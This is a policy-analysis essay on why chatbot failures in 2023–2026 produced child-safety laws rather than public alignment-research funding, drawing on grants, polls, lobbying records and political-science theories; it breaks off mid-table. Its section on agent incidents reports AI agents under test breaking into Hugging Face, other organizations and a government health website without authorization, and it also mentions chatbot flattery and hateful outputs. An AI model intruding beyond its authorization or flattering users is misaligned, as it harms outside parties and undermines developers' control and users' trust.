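The Genesis Mission pays for scientists to use AI, for example through research awards, datasets and laboratories. A project that uses a model to find a better battery material may depend heavily on the model's reliability, but its purpose is to improve batteries. Some of the 278 projects could incidentally help alignment research. The program is roughly 13 times the combined value of the 2026 commitments to Resolution, LawZero and the multi-agent fund, but almost none of it fits the definition of alignment funding.

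The $5 billion is not all new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Federal research spending was due to fall overall in 2027, and lawmakers questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Alignment researchers hoping for a successor to the NSF's 2023 program were therefore competing for a shrinking budget at an agency that also had to help pay for Genesis.

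Britain has made a similar distinction between AI research and alignment, though less sharply. UKRI, its main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030. The planned subjects include explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved, which overlap with alignment, but also edge computing and sustainable AI, which mostly do not. Sims describes an earlier £8.22 million for a Laboratory for AI Security Research, intended to strengthen Britain's cyber defenses and support growth. Adding up everything with "AI" and "safety" or "security" in its name would make alignment research look many times better funded than it is.

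### The agent incidents and the official response

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model in training had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times. The companies had not authorized any of these intrusions, and the victims had not agreed to take part in the tests.

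These incidents differ from the chatbot failures in ways that matter to a government. People can stop using a chatbot, but Hugging Face was affected without being a user. The developers had also failed to contain their own systems during a test, which is close to alignment researchers' main fear. And a hacked government website is a security problem, and states already have ministries, agencies and budgets for those.

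Officials responded quickly. Besides the letters and lawsuits from state attorneys general, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in September. Later that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach, so it does not appear to have been a response to the attack.

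On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms do not include a fund for research outside the companies.

Frontier-developer laws, which regulate the companies that train the most advanced models, are harder to connect with the attack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the state's ban on flattery toward minors. A notice on the legal site Mondaq described the act as final in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. The incidents therefore did not lead to the act, though they may lead New York to enforce it more strictly or encourage other states to copy it.

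After the attack, OpenAI pledged to spend more on intervening when models misbehave. This pledge ties spending to an incident more explicitly than any of the grants do. But OpenAI gave no amount, and a company under investigation has an obvious reason to promise more spending on safety.

### Did the incidents bring in the money?

In a simple comparison, agent incidents look much more effective than chatbot failures at attracting funding. After the attack on Hugging Face, LawZero was promised C$300 million and Britain's AI Security Institute another £120 million. After GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise for Hitler, the public response was mostly lawsuits and child-safety rules.

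Timing alone is weak evidence that a chatbot failure led to funding. Canada's investment in July 2025 came three weeks after Grok's posts, but hardly anyone would attribute it to them without a document linking the two. Claims about the grants of autumn 2026 need the same kind of evidence.

The documents point to an earlier start for LawZero. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) records that the two countries signed a declaration on February 14, 2026, naming LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. Five days later, Solomon said Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). LawZero was already planning to grow to more than 200 staff.

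A news summary, The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cites an unnamed source who put the sum under discussion at more than $100 million. One anonymous source, reported second-hand, is weak evidence. But if the figure is right and in Canadian dollars, at least two-thirds of Canada's eventual C$150 million was already under discussion five months before the attack. The incidents could then have added at most C$50 million to the Canadian share, and perhaps nothing.

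Even the date of the announcement may have had little to do with the incidents. Solomon and Wildberger announced the funding at All In, an AI conference in Montreal. In February, Canada had already invited Germany to be Country of the Year at the September conference, which made it an ideal occasion for the two ministers to announce a joint project.

The incidents could more plausibly have affected the German share. The February declaration called LawZero only a potential partner, and no German amount seems to have been public then. Germany could have decided on €100 million after July, when uncontrolled agents were in the news and Wildberger could more easily defend the expense, but it could equally have settled the amount in the spring. A letter of intent or a declaration isn't a grant, and governments let many of them lapse. The incidents may therefore have helped keep the project going,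 which would matter even if they did not increase the funding.

Britain's £120 million is also hard to attribute to the incidents, because the AI Security Institute already existed and governments normally announce new spending around the budget. On October 22, two days before the announcement, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Ministers could not have designed a package of this size in two days, so the PHP flaws probably helped them present it but did not cause it. The same could be true of the agent incidents, though those had more time to affect the plans.

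The British package gave slightly more money to cyber defense (£130 million) than to the institute (£120 million). If the incidents influenced the package, that split would be a reasonable reaction, because a government that has just seen an AI system break into a website may want to strengthen websites before investigating why the system attacked.

Insiders' warnings make the cause harder to identify. BetaKit reported the LawZero announcement alongside recent statements by several AI researchers that the technology could "kill all humans", perhaps within a decade. Ministers heard about the warnings and the incidents in the same weeks. Some of the warnings may have been reactions to the incidents, in which case the two are not really separate causes.

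Advances in models could explain both the incidents and the grants. A model has to be very capable to break into another company's computers, and the same progress makes people expect superintelligence sooner. It also makes alignment research a more attractive investment, if Resolution is right that models can now help with it. The funders behind the multi-agent fund acted before the July attack, which suggests that advances in capability were enough to motivate some funders.

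The chatbot failures had no such advantage. Sydney appeared when far fewer people believed that AI would soon do a researcher's job, and GPT-4o's flattery seemed more foolish than powerful. The difference in research money is due to timing, with 2026 unlike the years before it, rather than to whether the system was an agent or a chatbot. A serious chatbot failure in late 2026, with no agents in the news, would test this better.

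Donors also had more to give. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported in March that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year. In 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, to fight malaria. It and the charity evaluator GiveWell gave $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving had also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected larger donations.

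Malaria funding is a useful comparison because an AI incident can't explain a sudden increase in spending on mosquito nets. If Coefficient Giving was also giving much more to malaria in the year it made a large alignment grant, the grant needs less explanation, because a richer donor may fund projects it had liked for years. Coefficient Giving still had to choose Resolution over its other options, and a larger budget doesn't explain that choice.

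The evidence therefore supports only a modest role for the agent incidents. They gave LawZero a timely argument and may have enlarged or protected grants already under discussion, but no evidence shows that they started any of the grants in the table. No funder or recipient made even this kind of argument about chatbot failures in 2025 or 2026.

German and British budget papers could settle much of this. If Germany had set aside €100 million for LawZero before July, the incidents can have had little effect on the size of the largest public alignment grant of the period. If that figure first appeared in a draft from August, the case that the incidents influenced it becomes much stronger.

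## What surveys and lobbying records show

Legislators who passed chatbot rules for children but didn't fund alignment research may have been following public opinion. Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in 2025 and 2026, but very few about research.

### What pollsters asked

Two groups asked about children. The Institute for Family Studies worked with YouGov on a poll about what Congress should do first (*Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*). The National Parents Union (2026) surveyed parents about safeguards, and Education Week (2026) reported the results. Gallup and Fox News (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*) asked about regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also covers regulation. Only Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*,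 asked about public funding for research.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | August 2025 or later | 2,000 voting-age Americans | Should Congress first block state AI laws that could burden companies, or pass "guardrails to protect children from AI-related harms"? | 90% chose guardrails |
| National Parents Union | February 12–18, 2026 | 1,511 parents of public-school students | Should chatbots warn before sensitive topics, alert parents to harmful ones, and require a parent's permission? | 86%, 85% and 79% in favor |
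| Gallup | 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Balara, for Fox News | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" (none, or mandatory safety and security standards) | 78% standards, 8% none |
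| Eom and colleagues | October 7–16, 2025 | 2,519 adults | "Overall, I support… federal funding for research that involves artificial intelligence" | 46.5% agreed, 32.2% disagreed |

The 90% figure probably overstates how settled people's views are. The Institute for Family Studies asked respondents to weigh addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide among children against an industry's growth, and few people would pick the industry. Only two of its 2,000 respondents answered "I don't know", while 11% of Gallup's were unsure, so the format may have discouraged that answer. But Fox News drew its sample at random from a voter file and found a four-to-one majority for putting the public interest first, so the general preference is real.

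Parents are also less hostile to AI than the campaigns in their name might suggest. A spring survey by YouGov (2026) found that 44% of parents with children under 18 expected AI to affect their own lives positively, compared with 27% of other adults. Parents who like AI may still want safeguards, such as a warning before a chatbot discusses self-harm.

The question about federal research funding is a poor measure of support for alignment research because it covers any research that involves AI. Someone who fears AI might oppose that funding but still want more work on safety. People aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society (57.4%) and the least likely to support federal funding (37% for, 37% against).

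The AI Policy Institute came closer to the subject with two questions. In one, 84% agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Respondents had to accept or reject both ideas together, and Congress could address the risk through a ban or inspections as well as research. The other question, asked in two versions, offered a ban on AI more powerful than today's until further research proved it safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Neither version mentioned who would pay for the research, so a person could choose the ban just to slow AI down.

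None of these pollsters asked people to choose between protecting children and funding alignment research, so public demand for that research is unmeasured. Legislators who ignored it did not go against any known majority. Almost everyone supports protecting children when the question doesn't mention a cost. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to divide a fixed sum, say $100 million, among enforcement, help for families and research.

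It is also uncertain how much these opinions affected votes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but just 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both.

By the November midterms, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Concern may have grown after the summer's agent incidents, but the two survey questions are very different, and the second included data centers, which people may oppose because of electricity prices.

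### Who brought the chatbot bills forward

Bereaved parents made the most visible case for new laws. In September 2025, parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about children who had harmed themselves or died after using chatbots. They urged senators not to override state AI laws (Carson 2025, *A New Section 230*).

In California, Senator Steve Padilla sponsored SB 243, the companion-chatbot law of 2025, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sponsored AB 1064, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Bauer-Kahan said the outcry over suicides and sexual role-play helped the bill pass the Assembly with votes from both parties, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

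The California Senate passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 4, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, while Congress was still debating a ban on state AI laws. The US Senate rejected that ban on July 1, 2025, and the Raines did not sue OpenAI until late August. Their case may have helped the bill through its final stages, but it cannot have been the reason for introducing it.

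Much of the organized support came from groups such as Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had already fought social-media companies. Hochul also made the connection to social media when she signed New York's second law. She said it built on the state's Safe for Kids Act and told technology companies that they would not be allowed "to monetize our children's mental health", Engadget reported.

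These groups and their allies in office already had remedies from the earlier fight. In Congress, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed the CHATBOT Act, under which companies would build "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026)). Senator Jon Husted's bill would require age verification and parental consent. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* offers legislators ready-made text based on the principle that chatbots are "products, not people".

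In the reported testimony and campaigns, organized groups asked for disclosure, age checks, audits, parental controls and the right to sue. None asked for alignment funding. A written submission could still contain such a request, because reporters usually cover only the main demands. Even Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns on the risks of advanced AI as well as on children's safety, used the parents' testimony to argue for liability and against federal interference with state laws. His group also polled over 2,000 voters and found that 63% were concerned about chatbots designed for romantic relationships (MacKenzie, *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots' Impacts, Polling Finds*).

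Padilla gave a practical reason to prefer rules when he told Lima-Strong that he wanted "something that can be in place this January". A company can add a crisis protocol in a few months. A research program might take years to produce anything a parent would notice, and its benefits would be hard to attribute to the senator who sponsored it.

### What the companies wanted

Technology trade groups first opposed both California bills, then backed SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064 after winning concessions. The Tech Oversight Project complained that the amendments dropped outside audits, delayed some requirements and exempted video games and smart speakers. It withdrew its support days before the final vote, as did Common Sense Media and California's pediatricians, who warned that the law could mislead parents into thinking their children were safe. California's 2026 law, however, requires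 outside audits.

The trade groups mainly argued that AB 1064 covered far too much. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the bill's definition. CCIA's Aodhan Downey objected to "subjective" standards, including a restriction on companions that put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of accuracy. Putting validation ahead of accuracy is close to a definition of sycophancy, so California considered a rule against sycophancy a year before New York banned it. CCIA made much the same complaint about vagueness both times.

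In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying, CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, reported $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The four industry groups together outspent the two advocacy groups by about five to one. But these figures cover all the bills each group worked on and leave out the weeks just before the final votes. The American Innovators Network also spent over $50,000 on digital ads about California politics in three months, including more than two dozen against AB 1064.

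OpenAI's role in California is harder to trace. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). By March 2026, the Chamber of Progress counted OpenAI as a member, but that does not establish what OpenAI asked of the group during the fight over AB 1064. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that some companies, including OpenAI, were tightening their own rules to ward off federal ones. In the same article, Meta responded to reports about its chatbots and children by saying that its policies prohibit sexualized content involving minors, and it blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in an internal document.

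Google's role is clearer in several other states. In early 2026, lawmakers in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified three differences from Oregon's text:

- Five of the six bills exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could spare some popular chatbots from Google and Meta.
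- The bills restricted lawsuits by injured people, and the strictest let only the attorney general enforce them.
- The bills narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", for example.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in drafting the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". He also objected to the age rules, which he thought could push companies into collecting more user data.

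The shared wording makes coordination likely, but it does not show who wrote the first draft. Model bills are an ordinary tool, and EPIC publishes one openly. The exemptions are stronger evidence of what companies wanted, because they would help firms like Google. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also proposed a milder set of federal rules, which would require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards, and require protocols for questions about self-harm.

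Lobbying records can show contact and requests, but they can't establish influence, and they can miss contact that matters. In 2025 Google emailed small businesses asking them to sign a petition against a California privacy bill. The petition was in the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group that Google helps fund, and Google took no public position on the bill. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails from a reporter, according to KPBS's *Google launched behind-the-scenes campaign against California privacy legislation; it passed anyway* (2025). He later added liability protections for browser companies, and credited "colleagues and stakeholders" when asked who had wanted them. Google may have won that change, or Lowenthal may have made it to avoid a second veto.

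### Preemption and the exception for children

The industry's larger goal was preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and argued that companies need one standard. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also complained that some state laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the data they could use to do it.

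Preemption of state AI laws is unpopular with voters. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules without that time limit.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Republican leaders in the House then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

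The order has an exception for state child-safety laws, as Inside Investigator reported. The exception only limits what officials may propose in a federal preemption law, and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law. State legislators could still infer from it that child safety was the subject the White House was least likely to fight over.

Child safety also became part of the bargaining over state AI laws. In June 2026, the White House offered to support federal online-safety laws, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. In March, National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) had already attacked a House children's bill, the KIDS Act, as a legal shield for the industry that would weaken stronger state protections.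 The group published its poll of parents in the same press release, which is a reason to read the poll's questions with some care.

The leading House proposal, a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft's research topics include AI testbeds, public data and federal grand challenges, according to the contents list in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*. The word "alignment" appears in one heading, where it refers to aligning technical standards between countries.

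In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but leave state protections for minors in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed turning the bill into a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI preemption law.

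An exception like this can influence state legislators even if no preemption law passes. A bill about children and chatbots polls well, has parents willing to testify, and faces little risk that the federal government will try to override it. A bill that makes developers publish safety plans takes the same work to pass and could end up in federal court. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, drew suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on them, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices.

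Utah's HB 286 is a more direct test because it covered both subjects. It would have required large developers to publish a public-safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children could access, a child-protection plan. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died despite its child-protection provisions (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A sponsor who wanted to avoid similar opposition could reasonably keep those provisions and drop the rest.

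The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce it. After defying the White House, he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Yet he too would leave children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Google proposes a similar division, with a special regulator for the most advanced models and mostly existing law for more familiar harms. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that this classification is itself a way to steer lawmakers.

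The exception probably strengthened a preference that legislators already had. It cannot have started the pattern, because New York and California passed their first chatbot laws before Trump signed the order. It also did not deter everyone, since New York still adopted the RAISE Act for frontier developers.

Preemption is a much weaker explanation for the lack of research money. The FRONTIER Act would restrict new duties on developers, and a state grant to a university laboratory imposes no such duties. A legislature that wanted to act on AI without provoking the federal government could have funded alignment research at almost no legal risk.

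## Explanations from policy research, tested against the record

Preemption cannot explain why no legislature responded to the chatbot failures by funding alignment research. Political scientists have long studied this puzzle in more general form. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why only some problems reach governments' agendas and why governments never adopt some of the policies that get that far. Chatbots reached the agenda, but it is harder to explain why legislators then chose age checks and crisis protocols over research.

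Four well-known theories bear on where the policy response went. All four predate ChatGPT, so nobody designed them to fit these events, but they are loose enough to fit many events in hindsight. A fair test therefore has to start from what each would have led someone to expect in early 2023.

### Sudden events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) gives natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples. Most of these events changed which issues dominated their policy field. Interest groups sometimes mobilized afterwards, often trying to expand the issue or contain it. Birkland's book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy.

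On this theory, each chatbot failure should have brought a burst of attention and a fight over what it meant, which is roughly what happened. After the deaths, children's advocates treated individual losses as evidence about a whole industry, while OpenAI blamed one user's misuse. Microsoft blamed long chats, and xAI blamed a few old instructions. Such narrow explanations limit the scope of an issue, whether or not the companies intended that.

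The deaths do not fit neatly as focusing events because the public did not learn of them when they happened. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine sued months later, and the lawsuits were the sudden public events. The families and their lawyers therefore partly chose the timing, and they described the problem as a defective product from the start.

Bing's Sydney persona is harder for the theory to explain. Its outbursts were sudden and strange and made front-page news, yet no law has been traced to them. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* allows for such cases, noting that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. That is surely true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Focusing events help explain when officials paid attention to chatbots, but do little to explain which remedy they would choose.

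### Ready-made solutions

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is more useful for explaining the choice of remedy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize his theory in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describing three separate streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains ideas and solutions developed inside and outside government, and the political stream contains conditions such as the national mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the three streams during a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend their time and money trying to join them.

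Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain why a policy solution may have to exist before a government finds the problem, contrary to the usual picture. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. Many opportunities to change policy arise, but most pass too soon for anyone to use them.

In 2023, this explanation would have predicted that governments would respond to chatbots with remedies they already had, and the record supports that well. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine is older than ChatGPT. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) lists policy changes that followed earlier AI controversies, including a California law that requires AI systems to identify themselves. Age checks and parental controls came from the fight over social media. Even New York's ban on flattery had a forerunner in AB 1064, the bill that California's governor vetoed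 in 2025.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, fits this explanation just as well. It already had a project, and a declaration of interest from Canada and Germany, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The incidents gave Bengio a more vivid problem for his existing solution.

The lack of a ready proposal only partly explains the lack of alignment money after the chatbot failures, because a research grant is one of the easiest policies to draft. The National Science Foundation was already running a grant program on safe AI in 2023, the year of the Sydney failures, and a senator could have proposed doubling it. The lack of a policy entrepreneur seems to have mattered more. Bereaved parents wanted protection for children, while many people who wanted more alignment research were worried about far more capable systems. Nobody in the reported testimony and campaigns presented alignment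 research as a solution to the parents' problem.

Kingdon's theory is easy to misuse, since anyone can find a policy window in hindsight for a law that passed. DeLeo and colleagues report that critics have faulted its users for lacking rigor and defining its concepts inconsistently. They found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited this body of work, but only 334 that applied the theory by their criteria. The test is fairer than usual here because dated bills and declarations show that the remedies existed before the events they were later used to answer.

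### Who gets rules and who gets money

Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argue that a policy depends heavily on how the public sees the people it affects. Elected officials want to solve problems and be reelected. They therefore consider how a group will react to a policy, and also how everyone else will react to seeing that group helped or burdened. This gives four types of group:

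| Type | Power and image | Examples | Treatment to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Strong, well regarded | Business, veterans, scientists | Money and technical help; voluntary rules where possible |
| Contenders | Strong, poorly regarded | The rich, big unions | Hidden benefits; burdens that look heavier than they are |
| Dependents | Weak, well regarded | Children, mothers | Shows of concern, prohibitions and requirements, little money |
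| Deviants | Weak, poorly regarded | Criminals, drug addicts | Punishment |

The 1993 paper's account of dependents closely fits the chatbot laws. In that account, officials want to appear to support children but find it hard to direct resources to them, so they permit, prohibit or require things instead. They also tend to leave such policies to lower levels of government or to families. With chatbots, the states acted while Congress mostly did not, and many of the new protections rely on parents to link accounts and change settings.

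Alignment grants go to scientists, who belong to a different type. Schneider and Ingram expect governments to fund such groups generously and to justify the funding by national defense or economic competitiveness. Their example is US science and technology policy, which then distributed more than $75 billion a year to corporations and universities. The Canadian and German ministers justified LawZero's grant in much the same way, citing sovereignty and jobs, and Britain presented its package as protection against threats. This is the only one of the four theories that accounts for both the rules for children and the research money that arrived for other reasons.

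Schneider and Ingram's theory explains the treatment of companies less well. If AI developers are advantaged, officials should have avoided punishing them, yet California's 2026 law allows heavy penalties and many states have sued OpenAI. If developers are contenders, the theory would expect complex, vague laws that do them little damage. New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" is vague because it leaves the terms undefined, but the trade group CCIA did not see the vagueness as a benefit and asked the governor for a veto.

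The argument can also be circular. If the only sign that children are "dependents" is that they get rules instead of money, their image cannot explain the rules. Robert Lieberman raised this objection, and he, Ingram and Schneider debate it in *Social Construction (Continued)*. The theory needs separate evidence of how people see each group, and for a long time it had little. *Social Construction and Policy Design*, by Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, counted 111 empirical applications of the theory between 1993 and 2013, but *Reproducible and Replicable* (Kreitzer and Smith, 2018) noted that nobody had systematically sorted the politically important groups into the four types. For children and chatbots, opinion polls provide some of the missing evidence by showing broad support for protecting children.

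Teenagers are harder to classify than small children. *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* finds examples of young people in all four types. Both sides of the chatbot debate are in effect arguing about which type a 16-year-old belongs to. OpenAI's defense in the Raine case treats Adam as a user who broke the rules, while New York's law treats everyone his age as someone to protect.

### Does attention fade?

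*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a cycle in how Americans pay attention to domestic problems. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly confident that the problem can be solved. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They lose interest, and the issue then gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals.

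Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, comes from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and is not exciting in itself. Chatbots meet the first two conditions, since few users are in serious danger and hundreds of millions find the products useful.

Attention to Sydney followed the cycle closely, and Microsoft was relaxing its limit on chats within days. Attention to companion chatbots has not followed it. The number of coordinated suits against OpenAI more than doubled during 2026, and New York and California each legislated twice. The lawsuits are a likely reason, because each new one is news and the lawyers have a professional interest in continuing after the public has moved on. But it is still early, and Downs did not say how long each stage should last. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review studies that test his claims directly.

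Peters and Hogwood ran one such test in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Almost every policy field had a clear peak decade, but activity did not fall back to its old level afterwards. In a group of fields with earlier peaks, it was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. Much of the later activity was succession, their term for replacing an old organization with a new one. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

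Chatbot regulation already shows some of this. Adam's Law replaced part of a California statute that was only a year old, and Britain's AI Safety Institute continues as the AI Security Institute. Once a government has accepted that it should address a problem, reformers can work on improving the first attempt instead of arguing for action.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether people discover the cost of solving a problem before or after the government acts. If they discover it afterwards, the new program already has staff, clients and a budget to defend. Downs's own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlasted the public's interest in the War on Poverty. A modest alignment program created in the weeks after Sydney might likewise have outlasted the news coverage. But such programs do not always last. The federal government abolished that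 office's successor in 1981, and after the National Science Foundation's 2023 program, researchers were still hoping for another.

### Budgets, costs and free speech

Other explanations depend less on attention than on what each institution can do. Attorneys general cannot appropriate money, so their lawsuits are unsurprising. State legislatures have more choice, even though their research budgets are small. California's legislature paid for AIDS research at the University of California in 1983, and the state's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research in 2004. Congress has a very large research budget, yet the senators who took up the parents' cause proposed family accounts and age verification.

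Cost is a related explanation. Companies pay most of the cost of obeying a rule, whereas a grant needs an appropriation that competes with funding for schools and hospitals. Schneider and Ingram wrote that officials "do not like to spend money on powerless groups". But the sums need not be large. The multi-agent research fund of June 2026 offered up to $10 million, which would be about 0.003% of California's annual budget of more than $300 billion. Companies also lobby against rules, a political obstacle that grants avoid. Budget pressure therefore explains why no state offered hundreds of millions of dollars better than it explains why none offered a few million.

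Free-speech law explains a narrower part of the pattern. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, but not misleading advertising or sexual images of real children. As this would predict, American officials did little about Grok's praise for Hitler and more about deceptive claims and sexual images. Governments with other laws reacted differently to Grok in the same week of July 2025. A Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians.

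Protecting children does not automatically satisfy the First Amendment, though. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. A ban on chatbots flattering teenagers falls somewhere between the two, since flattery is neither obscene nor ordinarily illegal. If courts strike down New York's ban, free-speech law could still help explain what legislators tried, but only through what they expected courts to allow.

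### Six cases compared

The table below compares the main chatbot failures and the agent incidents on four factors drawn from the theories. It includes one case not discussed above, in which X users had Grok make sexualized images of real women and children around the start of 2026. Congress had already made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

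| Case | Identifiable victims | Existing legal tool | Organized constituency | Ready proposal | Legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | No | Weak | No | No | None traced to it |
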